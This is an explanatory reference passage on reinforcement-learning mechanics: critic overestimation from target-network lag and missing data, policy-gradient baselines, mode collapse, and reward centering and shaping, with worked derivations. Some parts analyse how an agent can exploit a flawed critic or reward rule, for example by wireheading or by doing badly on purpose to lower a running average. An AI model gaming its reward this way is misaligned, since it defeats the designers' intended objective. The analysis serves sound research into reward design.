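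When the robot began to drive too fast in the workshop, the corridor's true value fell from 5 to 3. If the online critic already predicts 3 while the target network still predicts 5, then g is 2 and the value of turning in is overestimated by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If instead the stored data contain only slow trips and the online critic also still predicts 5, the overestimate is again 1.8, but g is zero and the whole error comes from f. Refreshing the target network would correct the error in the first case but not in the second.

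In the Hopper experiment's extreme setting, τ = 1, the target network is a copy of the online critic, so g is essentially zero. The divergence must therefore have come from fitting errors that built up through bootstrapping.

The sign of g also matters. When training goes well, values tend to rise, so an older copy is usually too low. Lag then makes the critic underestimate, the opposite of the error measured in 2018. Lag causes overestimates where values have recently fallen, as in the workshop, or where the critic is recovering from an earlier overestimate. In either case the total error can be large, because a constant gap at every later step adds up to γg/(1 − γ), or 99g at γ = 0.99.

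An error shared by all actions doesn't affect their ranking, so an average overestimate is poor evidence of exploitation. Palenicek and colleagues therefore compared predicted values with the returns from five runs of the current policy and measured how much the relative error varied. They found no direct link between this variation and learning performance. One agent did not reliably learn to make a simulated dog stand, even though the variation stayed small.

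### Errors from missing data

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured how accurate critics are on the actions the current policy prefers. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and set aside about 5% of its transitions for validation. At intervals they reset the simulator to the states in this set, let the current policy choose an action, and observed the outcome. The critic's error was higher on the validation data than on its training data, and higher still on the current policy's own actions. The agent already used common safeguards against overestimation, including two critics.

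The overestimation also grew as the number of updates per step of experience increased from 1 to 8 to 16. If τ was the same in all three runs, the target network needed the same number of updates to catch up, and therefore fewer steps of new experience at the higher settings. Its delay relative to the incoming data would then have shrunk while the overestimation grew, which suggests that missing data was a larger problem than the delay.

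Their remedy supports this reading. They replaced 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model of the environment, using the actions that the current policy would take. This removed both the extra error on the policy's own actions and the early overestimation. When the model used random actions instead, performance fell nearly to the level without model data. The critic needed data about the actions the actor was moving towards, not just more data.

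Voelcker and colleagues describe the actor as searching quasi-adversarially for overestimated values. To test this idea, they looked for the small changes to the policy's action that most altered the critic's estimate. On simulated humanoid tasks, critics trained without model data were more sensitive to such changes than critics trained with it, for at least part of training. This makes sharp false peaks in the critic's estimates plausible, although an estimate can also change quickly where the true value does.

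Ordinary training can correct some of these errors. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) contrasts online agents, which try an overrated action and learn from the result, with agents that must learn from a fixed dataset. But Voelcker and colleagues report that severe early overestimation took a long time to fade even though new data kept arriving.

Critics do not always overestimate. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank soft actor-critic's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights and found that the critics' values fell and the actor collected worse data. Soft actor-critic normally uses the smaller of two critics' estimates, and using their mean or maximum instead often restored performance. The third step of the 2018 argument may fail here. An actor could still exploit a critic that underestimates every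 action, because the critic may underestimate a bad action by less than a good one.

### Varying the delay alone

None of these experiments changes only the age of the target network. Pleiss and colleagues lengthened the interval between copies, which makes the target steadier but less recent. They call this conflict the *stability-recency trade-off*.

An experiment could isolate the effect of delay by varying the target network's age while keeping its refresh interval fixed. For example, every version of the algorithm could refresh its target every 1,000 updates, but one would copy the current online network while others copied the online network from 5,000 or 20,000 updates earlier. All versions should start from the same checkpoint and stored data, and the first comparisons should come soon after, before the policies collect different experience.

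An older network may also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to the policy's recent changes. A control could therefore add errors to the fresh target that match the differences between the old and fresh targets in size but are randomly reassigned among states and actions. Researchers would then check whether the actor moves towards actions that the old target overrates, and run each policy to measure its true return. If the policy is exploiting the delay, the critic's estimate should exceed the true return by more with the old targets than with the control.

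A cleaner test would use a task small enough to compute the exact values of both the current policy and an earlier one. Training one actor on each set of values would remove errors from noise and missing data, so any difference in true return would come from the age of the values.

### When two rankings disagree

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyzes mathematically when two measures of a policy's value must conflict. The paper is mainly about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, but its central theorem concerns value functions in general. Here a *value function* J gives each policy its expected discounted return in a task with finitely many states and actions.

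Let J₁ and J₂ be two such functions, neither of which gives every policy the same score, and suppose that they don't rank all policies identically. Suppose also that the set of available policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. By the theorem, the set then contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π).

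Switching from π′ to π raises the first value and lowers the second. The paper calls this a *value inversion*.

The proof compares the gradients of J₁ and J₂, the directions in which each rises fastest. If both gradients are nonzero at some policy in the open subset and point in different directions, some small change to the policy increases J₁ and decreases J₂. Otherwise, they point the same way throughout the subset wherever neither is zero. Each J is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends from the subset to all policies. J₁ and J₂ would then rank all policies identically, which contradicts the assumption.

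To apply the theorem to a learned critic, let J₁ be the true return and J₂ the score that the actor maximises. With a finite task and a frozen critic Q̂, this score is

J₂(π) = sum over s of d(s) × sum over a of π(a|s) Q̂(s, a),

where d(s) is the share of state s in the training data. This is also the policy's expected return in an artificial task with the same γ, in which the reward is (1 − γ)Q̂(s, a) and every state is drawn from d regardless of the action taken. (This construction is this reference's own.) So the score has the required form if the data include every state. The paper's corollaries cover pairs of tasks that differ in their rewards or in their transitions, and the artificial task differs in both. The proof treats the two functions separately enough that it appears to carry over.

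Deep reinforcement learning usually falls outside these assumptions. Robot control has continuous states and actions, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves to future work. Soft actor-critic's bonus for random behaviour adds logarithms, so its objective isn't a ratio of polynomials. A policy network may also have too few parameters to make every small change independently, so the set of policies it can represent need not contain an open subset. The paper gives an example with only three policies in which every possible transition model ranks them in the same order. Restricting the set to nearly deterministic or nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem, though, because the theorem still applies.

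Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't depend on why the critic is wrong. Delay, noise and missing data all meet its condition if they change the ranking. An inversion can also be small. When an actor changes from one policy to another, the gain in the critic's score minus the gain in true return equals the increase in the critic's error. If the critic's score is within B of the true return for both policies, this difference is at most 2B.

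Training may also never produce the harmful change. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the critic's gradient is (1, 0.2) and the true gradient is (1, −0.2). Increasing only the second parameter raises the critic's score and lowers the true return. But an actor that follows the critic's gradient moves mostly along the first parameter, and for a small step the true return rises in proportion to 1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. The risk of a harmful update is greater near the best policy, where the true gradient shrinks towards zero and even a slight slope in the critic's error can determine the direction of the update.

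## Does an out-of-date baseline mislead the policy gradient?

An out-of-date baseline does not change the average direction of the update in simple policy gradient algorithms, even if it is thousands of updates old. Its age does affect how much individual updates vary, which can determine which action the policy ends up choosing. These algorithms score each sampled action by the return that followed it, so the baseline is the only lagging number in the update. An actor that instead follows the slope of a critic's value estimates can go wrong when the critic is out of date.

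### Why the baseline's age cancels out

For a given state, let π(a) be the probability that the policy chooses action a, r the return that follows, and b the baseline. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters by a small multiple of

(r − b) × ∇log π(a),

where ∇log π(a), the *score*, is the direction that raises the log-probability of a fastest. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard proof that b drops out on average. Apart from its sign, its average contribution is

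b × sum over a of π(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a) = b × ∇(sum over a of π(a)) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The proof requires that the sampled action not influence the baseline b, but b doesn't have to be accurate. A moving average of earlier returns meets this condition for any τ, because every return in it came before the current action. Weaver and Tao note that a 1998 analysis by Marbach and Tsitsiklis attributed a bias to baselines other than the average reward, proportional to their difference from that average. Weaver and Tao point out that the constant of proportionality is zero, so these baselines add no bias.

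To see this in numbers, suppose that two actions earn 1 and 0.5 and that a softmax policy chooses each half the time. A softmax policy stores one number per action, the *logit*, and makes each probability proportional to e raised to that number. The score for the first logit is 0.5 when the policy takes the first action and −0.5 when it takes the second. (Unless a source is named, the worked examples and derivations from here on are this reference's own.)

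| Baseline | Gradient on first logit after action 1 | After action 2 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 2.25 | 0.125 | 2.125 |

The mean gradient estimate is the same in every row, but the noise changes with the baseline. With a baseline of 5, it takes 289 samples to bring the standard error of the average down to the size of the gradient, compared with 9 samples for a baseline of 0.

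An up-to-date baseline doesn't always give the least noisy gradient estimate. For two actions, Weaver and Tao cite a 1990 result by Dayan that the best baseline weights each action's reward by the *other* action's probability. If the policy above chooses the first action 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.95 but the best baseline is 0.55. A baseline still at the old average of 0.75 then gives the gradient estimate a standard deviation of 0.06, half of what the up-to-date average gives. For tasks that never end, Weaver and Tao show that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. In their three-state test, the best constant baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average at γ = 0.4 to almost exactly the average at γ = 0.99.

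### Where the proof stops

The proof no longer applies if the sampled action influences the baseline, or if the algorithm rescales the result by a number that depends on the sample.

Some running averages include the sample's own reward. Weaver and Tao's algorithms, for example, update the average with the newest reward before subtracting it. If the average moves a fraction τ of the way towards r, then

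r − new average = (1 − τ)(r − old average).

In a task with immediate rewards, the average gradient is therefore multiplied by 1 − τ and keeps its direction. At τ = 0.005, it shrinks by 0.5%. When rewards arrive late, the baseline may also include earlier rewards that came from the actions now receiving credit, which adds a small bias beyond this rescaling.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the current batch can do more damage. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. In a batch of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1. When a batch contains one of each action, A gets the +1 in 80% of cases. Batches with the same action twice have no net effect, so the average update favours A, the worse action. A standard deviation from earlier batches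 would avoid this bias, because the rewards would be divided by the same positive number whatever the new samples are.

Delay does cause bias in the *temporal-difference advantage*,

r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's estimate for a state, s is the current state and s′ the next one. The robot's action at the dock has no influence on V(dock), so an old value there adds only noise. But the action determines the next state, so an old value of V(s′) can change the ranking. In the earlier example of the robot that drives too fast, an outdated corridor value raises the workshop route's score from 2.7 to 4.5, above the kitchen's 4. If the robot picks each route half the time, the average gradient on the workshop's logit is 0.25 × (4.5 − 4) = +0.125 instead of 0.25 × (2.7 − 4) = −0.325. The policy climbs the error. Summing n actual rewards before using the critic multiplies the outdated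 estimate by γⁿ instead of γ, but makes the update noisier.

An average that the designer subtracts inside the reward itself also falls outside the proof, because the subtraction then repeats at every later step.

### Group means in language-model training

Developers who train language models often avoid an out-of-date baseline by generating several responses to the same prompt and using their mean reward as the baseline. This baseline is as recent as the responses.

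Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that using the group mean as a baseline is harmless, even though it includes each response's own reward and so seems to break the proof's condition. In a group of G responses, a reward minus the group mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between that reward and the mean of the other rewards. The mean of the others satisfies the condition, so using the group mean only shrinks the gradient, by an eighth when G is 8. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for this.

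The responses can also be out of date, because in asynchronous training an older version of the policy may have written them. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by multiplying each response's contribution to the gradient by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. With exact ratios, the baseline still has no effect on the average gradient. But a few very large ratios can dominate a batch, so developers often cap them. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, adding the same constant to every reward changes the average gradient.

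For example, let the older policy choose each of the two actions half the time, while the current one chooses the first 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. If the developer caps them at 1.2, the average weighted score for the first logit falls from 0 to −0.04. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, the average gradient becomes

0.04 + 0.04b.

The gradient is 0.07 with a baseline of 0.75 and 0.04 with a baseline of 0, and it changes sign when the baseline falls below −1. An old baseline can therefore mislead the update if the algorithm combines it with old samples and capped importance ratios.

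In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) remove this effect by subtracting the average weighted score from each sample's score. In the example, this makes the average gradient 0.07 for every baseline. Han and Hu prove that the subtraction is unnecessary if the algorithm uses a group mean and one ratio for the whole response. With a separate capped ratio for each token (piece of a word), a group mean alone generally leaves a bias, because the average weighted score then varies with the text so far and can be correlated with the reward.

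Computing the average score exactly requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. Marek and Ryabinin found that summing over only the top 32 tokens and approximating the rest worked as well as the full sum in every setting they tested. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) keeps the correction and adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the samples.

### An unbiased gradient can still settle on a poor action

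The proof concerns the average update, but a policy learns from individual updates, and each one changes which actions it samples next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this feedback can trap a policy even though the gradient is unbiased. They studied the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales updates to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax policy, sampling action a adds

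α(r − b)/π(a)

to its logit, where α is the step size.

If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline is fixed at −1, both actions get positive credit when sampled. Sampling the worse action therefore makes the policy more likely to sample it again, and each repeat raises its probability further. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour.

The chance that the policy never tries the better action is the product of the worse action's probabilities at every step. If the better action's probability starts at 1/4 and halves each time, the product is 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 0.58. Chung and colleagues prove that for any fixed baseline below 0, the policy has a positive chance of choosing the worse action forever. They ran 100 simulations of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs,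 most often with the largest step size.

The average update still points towards the better action in all these runs. If a trapped policy sampled that action, the update would be enormous, because it is divided by the action's tiny probability. These rare, large updates keep the average correct, but a trapped run may never sample the better action.

Less noise doesn't guarantee a better result. In another test, Chung and colleagues used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a starting policy that chose the worst action about 88% of the time. Raising or lowering the minimum-variance baseline by 0.5 gives equally noisy gradients, but some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline ended on a suboptimal action, while all the runs with the higher baseline found the best action. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed. That baseline can fall below 0.7, and the second-best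 action then gets positive credit whenever the policy samples it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees success in this problem because every update then favours the best action.

The pattern also appeared in a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the furthest room. Over 50 runs, low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner and tended to leave it on poor routes. With the baseline lowered by 1, the agent got stuck without reaching any goal. With high baselines, the agent received more reward, but its policy did not fully converge on the best route.

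### From a fixed baseline to a slow one

A fixed baseline never catches up, whereas a moving average does, so it can trap a policy only for a time. Suppose the average starts D below an action's reward and the policy samples only this action. Its advantages are D, (1 − τ)D, (1 − τ)²D and so on, which add up to

D/τ.

This sum measures the repeated credit for one kind of event. With τ = 0.005 and D = 1, the total is 200.

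In the problem with rewards of 1 and 0, suppose the moving average starts at −1, the policy starts at an even split, and the step size is 0.025. In the worst case, where the policy samples only the worse action, the natural gradient lowers the better action's probability to about 0.3%, and then the probability stops falling. Because it stays above zero, the policy will eventually try the better action, and a single try at that point would raise its probability to about 85%.

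If τ is 0.0005 instead, the total credit is 2,000 and the better action's probability falls to around 10⁻²², so in practice the policy would never try it again. The gradient is unbiased in both cases, but the slower baseline makes a temporary setback permanent. The worse action repeatedly gets credit for scoring above the baseline while it earns nothing extra, so this counts as exploitation. The baseline must be below the worse action's reward for this to occur, which can happen if the average starts at zero and all rewards are positive, or if rewards have recently risen for every action.

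In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) analysed a baseline that is never out of date because it always equals the current policy's true average return. They prove that with this baseline, the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1, and that the expected shortfall in return shrinks in proportion to 1/t over t updates. With noisy rewards, the step size has to shrink according to a formula that uses the true average rewards.

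Mei and colleagues attribute this result to less aggressive updates. Reduced noise doesn't explain it, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. Without a baseline, an action that the policy keeps sampling can drive the combined probability of the others down exponentially. With the exact baseline, the action's advantage shrinks as the policy comes to favour it, because the average return approaches that action's reward. The combined probability of the others then falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. This is just slow enough to ensure that the policy eventually tries another action, because the probability of never doing so is at most a product like 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which tends to zero.

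Convergence to the best action can be slow. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy began with an 88% probability of choosing an action worth 0.95 instead of the best one, worth 0.97. It took about 8 million updates to move away from that action. Mei and colleagues leave open the case where the algorithm must estimate its baseline, so neither their theorem nor the fixed-baseline result establishes how a slow-moving average affects learning in larger problems.

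The ordinary policy gradient takes smaller steps as the policy becomes more certain. Chung and colleagues prove that it converges in probability to the better of two actions. In their experiments, however, it could stay near the worse action for a long time with a negative baseline.

### The wedding and the party

Another worry is that a baseline can let training reinforce the same event without limit, even when the baseline is up to date on average. Turner and Einhorn (2023) illustrate this in an Alignment Forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, with a language model that completes "We had a". "Wedding" gets a reward of 1 and "party" gets 0.5. The baseline is a value estimate with a learning rate of 1, so it always equals the previous reward, and each update adds the advantage to the logit of the chosen word.

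| Episode | Word | Baseline | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

Each time the policy outputs "party", the baseline falls, so the next "wedding" looks better than expected and is reinforced again. The logit for "wedding" grows without limit and its probability approaches 100%. This is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a policy concentrates on one kind of output. Turner and Einhorn argue that a single kind of event should supply only a finite amount of reinforcement. They worry that training would otherwise keep reinforcing behavior that earns a badly specified reward.

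By the definition used here, the example isn't exploitation, because "wedding" really does earn more than "party". The oscillating baseline isn't what causes the unlimited growth either. If p is the probability of "wedding", an exact baseline would be 0.5 + 0.5p. The advantage of "wedding" would then be 0.5(1 − p), which is always positive, and that of "party" would be −0.5p, which is always negative. Every update would widen the gap between the two logits, on average by

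p × 0.5(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.5p = p(1 − p).

With the previous reward as the baseline, the gap widens by 0.5 whenever two successive words differ and otherwise stays the same. If p barely changes from one episode to the next, successive words differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average widening is again p(1 − p). If p starts at 0.5 and the gap widens by this average each episode, it reaches about 6.9 after 1,000 episodes and 13.8 after a million. It grows without end, roughly as the logarithm of the number of episodes. Lag or noise in the baseline changes the path of the logits, but not this limit.

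Turner and Einhorn's rule moves only the logit of the word that the policy chose, whereas the exact softmax gradient also moves the other word's logit. Under their rule, a baseline that is too low by k adds k(2p − 1) to the average widening, so a slow baseline would favour whichever word is already more likely while rewards are rising. Under the exact gradient, the average widening is p(1 − p) for any baseline.

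In the comments, one reader blamed the oscillation on the value estimate's constant learning rate and attributed mode collapse to a lack of exploration, not to oscillation. Someone defending the post replied that its alternative method converges even with a constant learning rate, and that oscillation did cause the collapse in the example. The calculation above supports the reader on oscillation. It also counts against Turner's suggestion that a decaying learning rate would probably stop the unlimited growth, because a value estimate that settled on the true average would still widen the gap.

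However, more exploration would not prevent this collapse, because the exact gradient takes both words into account at every step and still leads to the same limit. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) likewise argue that the goal of maximising expected return causes collapse onto a few outcomes (*Expected Return Causes Outcome-level Mode Collapse In Reinforcement Learning*).

### A separate baseline for each action

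Turner and Einhorn's alternative is the *action-conditioned temporal-difference error*, which subtracts the estimated value of the chosen action instead of the value of the state:

r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a).

In the example, the first "wedding" has an advantage of 1 and the first "party" has an advantage of 0.5. The estimates then match the rewards, so later episodes change nothing. The policy stops at a 62% probability of "wedding", with an average reward of 0.81 out of a possible 1.

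This baseline depends on the action, so the unbiasedness proof doesn't apply, and the bias is intentional. If all actions start equally likely, the method makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its reward. For example, rewards of 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies lead to probabilities of 27% and 73%.

One commenter objected that the policy should collapse completely for some choices, and gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for an action that might injure a coworker. If both actions started out equally likely, the method would leave a probability of about 1 in 24,000 for the dangerous action at every decision. Doubling all the rewards would reduce this to about 1 in 600 million, so safety would depend on the scale of the rewards.

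The same dependence weakens the protection against bad rewards. Turner and Einhorn consider an agent that earns 10 for eating pizza and 100 for *wireheading* (triggering its own reward directly), and that already chooses to wirehead 99% of the time. Although the credit is finite, their rule adds 90 to an initial logit gap of about 4.6, which leaves pizza with a final probability of around 10⁻⁴¹, not the 0.02% they give.

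Another commenter compared the idea with Q-Prop, an earlier algorithm that also used an action-dependent baseline, but only to reduce noise. Q-Prop added a term to cancel the resulting bias. According to the commenter, *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines* later found that the noise reduction was negligible and that Q-Prop's advantage came from a bug in how it scaled the correction.

Einhorn tested the new method on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Alternating between cooperation and defection earned the highest return. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each policy change, quickly collapsed onto this best strategy and alternated almost every time.

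The action-conditioned version also began by alternating with high probability, then slowly drifted back towards a mixture of strategies, with its average probability of alternating over ten trials rising above 0.9 and falling to about 0.7 after 10,000 epochs. The results varied between trials and depended on details such as whether the algorithm normalised the advantages. Turner and Einhorn couldn't tell whether the policy was approaching the predicted mixture, and a trial with different rewards made them think it was more likely approaching a uniform policy, which would ignore the rewards.

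They had hoped to compare the methods on language models in text adventure games, but the models didn't learn to play. Turner originally thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback was responsible for mode collapse in language models. He later wrote that the evidence had convinced him it was less responsible than he had thought, but he still considered the theoretical analysis correct under its assumptions.

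## Can an agent profit when its reward is smoothed or measured against a running average?

A baseline that appears only in the gradient does not change the agent's reward. If the designer instead subtracts the moving average from the reward itself, the agent can lower the average by doing badly for a while, then receive higher rewards as it recovers. With plain subtraction, the agent never gains overall from doing this in a task that never ends, but small changes to the rule can let it benefit.

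### Why holding back earns nothing

Let r be the latest reward and b the moving average just before it. The average then moves a fraction τ of the way towards r, so

r − b = (new b − old b)/τ.

When these scores are added up over any period, all the intermediate values of b cancel, which leaves

sum of (r − b) = (final b − initial b)/τ.

(Derivations and worked examples in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

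A cycle of behaviour that returns b to its starting value therefore scores zero in total. Suppose the cleaning robot now works without a break and picks up a piece of litter on every second step, with τ = 0.5. The average eventually alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. The robot scores +2/3 on each step with litter and −2/3 on each step without.

The cancellation happens because subtracting the average eventually removes each reward in full. One extra point raises b by τ, and this excess is then multiplied by 1 − τ at each step. The later deductions are therefore τ, τ(1 − τ), τ(1 − τ)² and so on, which add up to one point.

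But this also means that a robot that picks up litter on every step ends up scoring nothing per step, just like a lazy one. Discounting restores the difference, because the deductions come later than the reward and so count for less. Let R be the discounted true return over an infinite horizon and B the discounted sum of the averages. The update rule is new b = (1 − τ) × old b + τr. Discounting both sides and summing over all steps gives

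B − initial b = γ(1 − τ)B + γτR.

Solving for B and subtracting it from R gives the discounted sum of the scores:

((1 − γ)R − initial b)/(1 − γ + γτ).

The initial b is the same for every policy, and the formula multiplies R by a positive number, so the subtraction preserves the ranking of policies. An agent that holds back gives up one point now and recovers less than one point later. The subtraction does, however, shrink the differences between policies. At γ = 0.99, about 67% of any difference in return remains with τ = 0.005, but only 9% with τ = 0.1, so a critic of the same accuracy would be less able to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

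The critic also needs b as an input. A higher b doesn't change the ranking of actions in a given state, but a critic without this input will learn an average over the levels of b that usually occur in that state. It may then undervalue states that the agent tends to reach after a good run, when b is high.

### Rules that make the cycle pay

The cancellation depends on the bad steps losing as much as the good steps gain. If only improvements count, so that the reward is max(0, r − b), the alternating robot still scores 2/3 on each step with litter but loses nothing on the others, so it averages 1/3 per step. A robot that always picks up litter scores zero once b has caught up with r.

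A slower average doesn't solve this. If b barely moves and the robot picks up litter on a fraction p of steps, b stays close to p and the score is about p(1 − p) per step. The score peaks at 1/4 when p is one half. For rewards of 0 and 1, p(1 − p) is also the variance, so the robot scores higher when it is less consistent.

Unequal rates have a similar effect. Let b move by a fraction u of the distance when it rises and d when it falls. Over a cycle in which b rises and falls by a total of U each way, the score is

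U × (1/u − 1/d).

The agent gains points over each cycle if the running average falls faster than it rises, and loses points if it falls more slowly. A designer might choose a faster fall to let the agent recover quickly from a bad spell, but this would also reward the agent for having bad spells.

Many algorithms also divide rewards by a running measure of their spread, so a point is worth more when recent rewards have varied little. Suppose the reward is (r − b)/σ, where σ² is a moving average of (r − b)² and both averages use τ = 0.5. If the robot picks up litter on every third step, σ is small just before each pickup and larger during the two empty steps, so the positive reward from the pickup exceeds the combined negative rewards from the empty steps.

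| Reward | Repeating pattern of r | True average | Long-run score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − b, τ = 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| max(0, r − b), τ = 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | +0.33 |
| r − b, rising by 0.1 and falling by 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | +0.36 |
| (r − b)/σ, τ = 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | +0.16 |
| (r − b)/σ, τ = 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | −0.16 |

A steady reward of 1 has a long-run score of zero under every rule in the table. Under the last rule, a robot that usually fails outscores one that usually succeeds. Dividing all rewards by a fixed scalar leaves the order of policies in a continuing task unchanged. Naik and colleagues write that this also holds for a changing scalar, but it can fail when the scalar depends on the agent's own recent rewards.

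Learning-progress bonuses, which reward an agent when its predictions of its surroundings improve, can have the same weakness. If the bonus is a moving average of past prediction errors minus the newest error, the first identity applies with the sign reversed, and an agent that learns something, forgets it and learns it again gains nothing overall. If the agent isn't penalized when its predictions get worse, it gains reward each time it relearns.

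The differential Sharpe ratio, a reward for trading programs, is a less clear-cut case. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, and the differential version scores each trade by the rate at which it would change a running estimate of that ratio. Because each score is a derivative, the scores cancel only approximately over a cycle. If each trade returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then for small τ the long-run score per trade is about +0.28τ when p is 0.1 and −0.5τ when p is 0.5, even though the Sharpe ratio is only 1/3 at p = 0.1 and is 1 at p = 0.5. However, the better trader gains more while the running ratio is first rising. With τ = 0.01, the worse trader would need about 8,600 trades to overtake it in total score, so a program with an ordinary discount factor would have little reason to prefer the worse strategy.

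### When the run ends before the bill arrives

Even the plain subtraction can go wrong in an episodic task, because the end of the episode cancels any deductions still to come. Without discounting, and with b starting at zero, a reward is in effect multiplied by 1 on the last step, by 1 − τ on the step before, by (1 − τ)² on the one before that, and so on. With τ = 0.1 and ten steps, 2 pieces of litter on the first step score 2 × 0.9⁹ = 0.77, while 1 piece on the last step scores 1, so a robot choosing between them would score higher by skipping the larger pile.

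If the average carries over to the next episode, the deductions fall there instead, outside the return that training maximises.

Subtracting the average reward can also remove the agent's incentive to finish a task. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid in which the agent receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward zero, and all policies become equally good. A moving average that starts at zero approaches −1 gradually, so the adjusted rewards shrink towards zero. With τ = 0.1, they total −10 if the agent wanders forever and −9.95 if it walks straight to a goal 50 steps away.

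With discounting, a run that ends after T steps has the score

((1 − γ)R − initial b + γ^T × final b)/(1 − γ + γτ),

where R now covers only those T steps. The last term in the numerator is the only change from the infinite case, and it favours policies that finish with a high average. It fades if every run is long, since γ^T is about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000.

### Reward centering in practice

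Naik and colleagues designed reward centering for continuing tasks, where simply subtracting the average reward is safe. In their 2024 experiments, they evaluated agents by the uncentred rewards collected, so a policy that improved only its centred score would have shown no gain.

The main test was a queuing problem. Jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. Over 50 runs, ordinary Q-learning did worse when the discount factor was close to 1, but Q-learning with centering did not. Centering also reduced the typical size of the best action's value late in training, from 268 to 0.42 at γ = 0.99.

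Adding the same constant, between −8 and 8, to every reward substantially changed how well ordinary Q-learning performed, although it doesn't change which policy is best. With centering, Q-learning performed similarly for all the constants. Naik and colleagues found the same broad pattern in three other small tasks, two of which they also tested with neural networks. In a preliminary test of PPO on six simulated robots, centering improved performance slightly.

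In off-policy training, a simple running average estimates the average reward of the policy that collected the data rather than the policy of interest. Naik and colleagues showed this on a row of seven states, where leaving the right end earns 7 points and leaving the left end earns 1. The policy of interest moves left or right with equal probability and averages 0.25 points per step. When the data came from a policy that moved right 70% of the time, the running average climbed from zero to about 0.5. The error in the value estimates fell as the average passed 0.25, rose sharply, then fell again as the values adapted to the wrong average.

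Their solution updates the average from the critic's prediction error, weighted by the importance-sampling ratio. They prove that Q-learning with this kind of centering converges in the tabular case, although the average it settles on need not be exact. In a special case where the best policy visits all n state-action pairs equally often, the estimate is

ηn/(1 − γ + ηn)

of the true average, where η is the step size of the average relative to that of the values. With n = 100, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 99%. Like any constant error in the average, the remainder leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

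In 2025, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* tested centering on larger tasks, using simulated robots and Atari games and five algorithms, including DDPG, soft actor-critic, PPO and DQN. Centering based on prediction errors improved performance in many tasks and maintained it in the rest. Centering with a simple moving average was less effective, but it still helped the off-policy algorithms despite its bias. A high discount factor still reduced final performance in these larger tasks, though much less sharply than without centering, whereas centering had prevented this decline in the small tasks of 2024.

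Some of these tasks had natural breaks, such as a robot falling over. The study treated each reset as an ordinary step with a penalty, so rewards after the reset still counted. This also means the agent can't escape the moving average's deductions by ending a run. Agents trained this way collected more reward than agents trained on separate episodes, partly by accepting more frequent resets.

### The general rule behind the cancellation

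Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Its best-known safe form is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The robot could have a higher potential near litter, for example, so that it earns something for approaching. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step removes the potential that the previous step added. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a run of T steps that begins in state s₀ and ends in state s_T therefore has

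shaped return = true return + γ^T × Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

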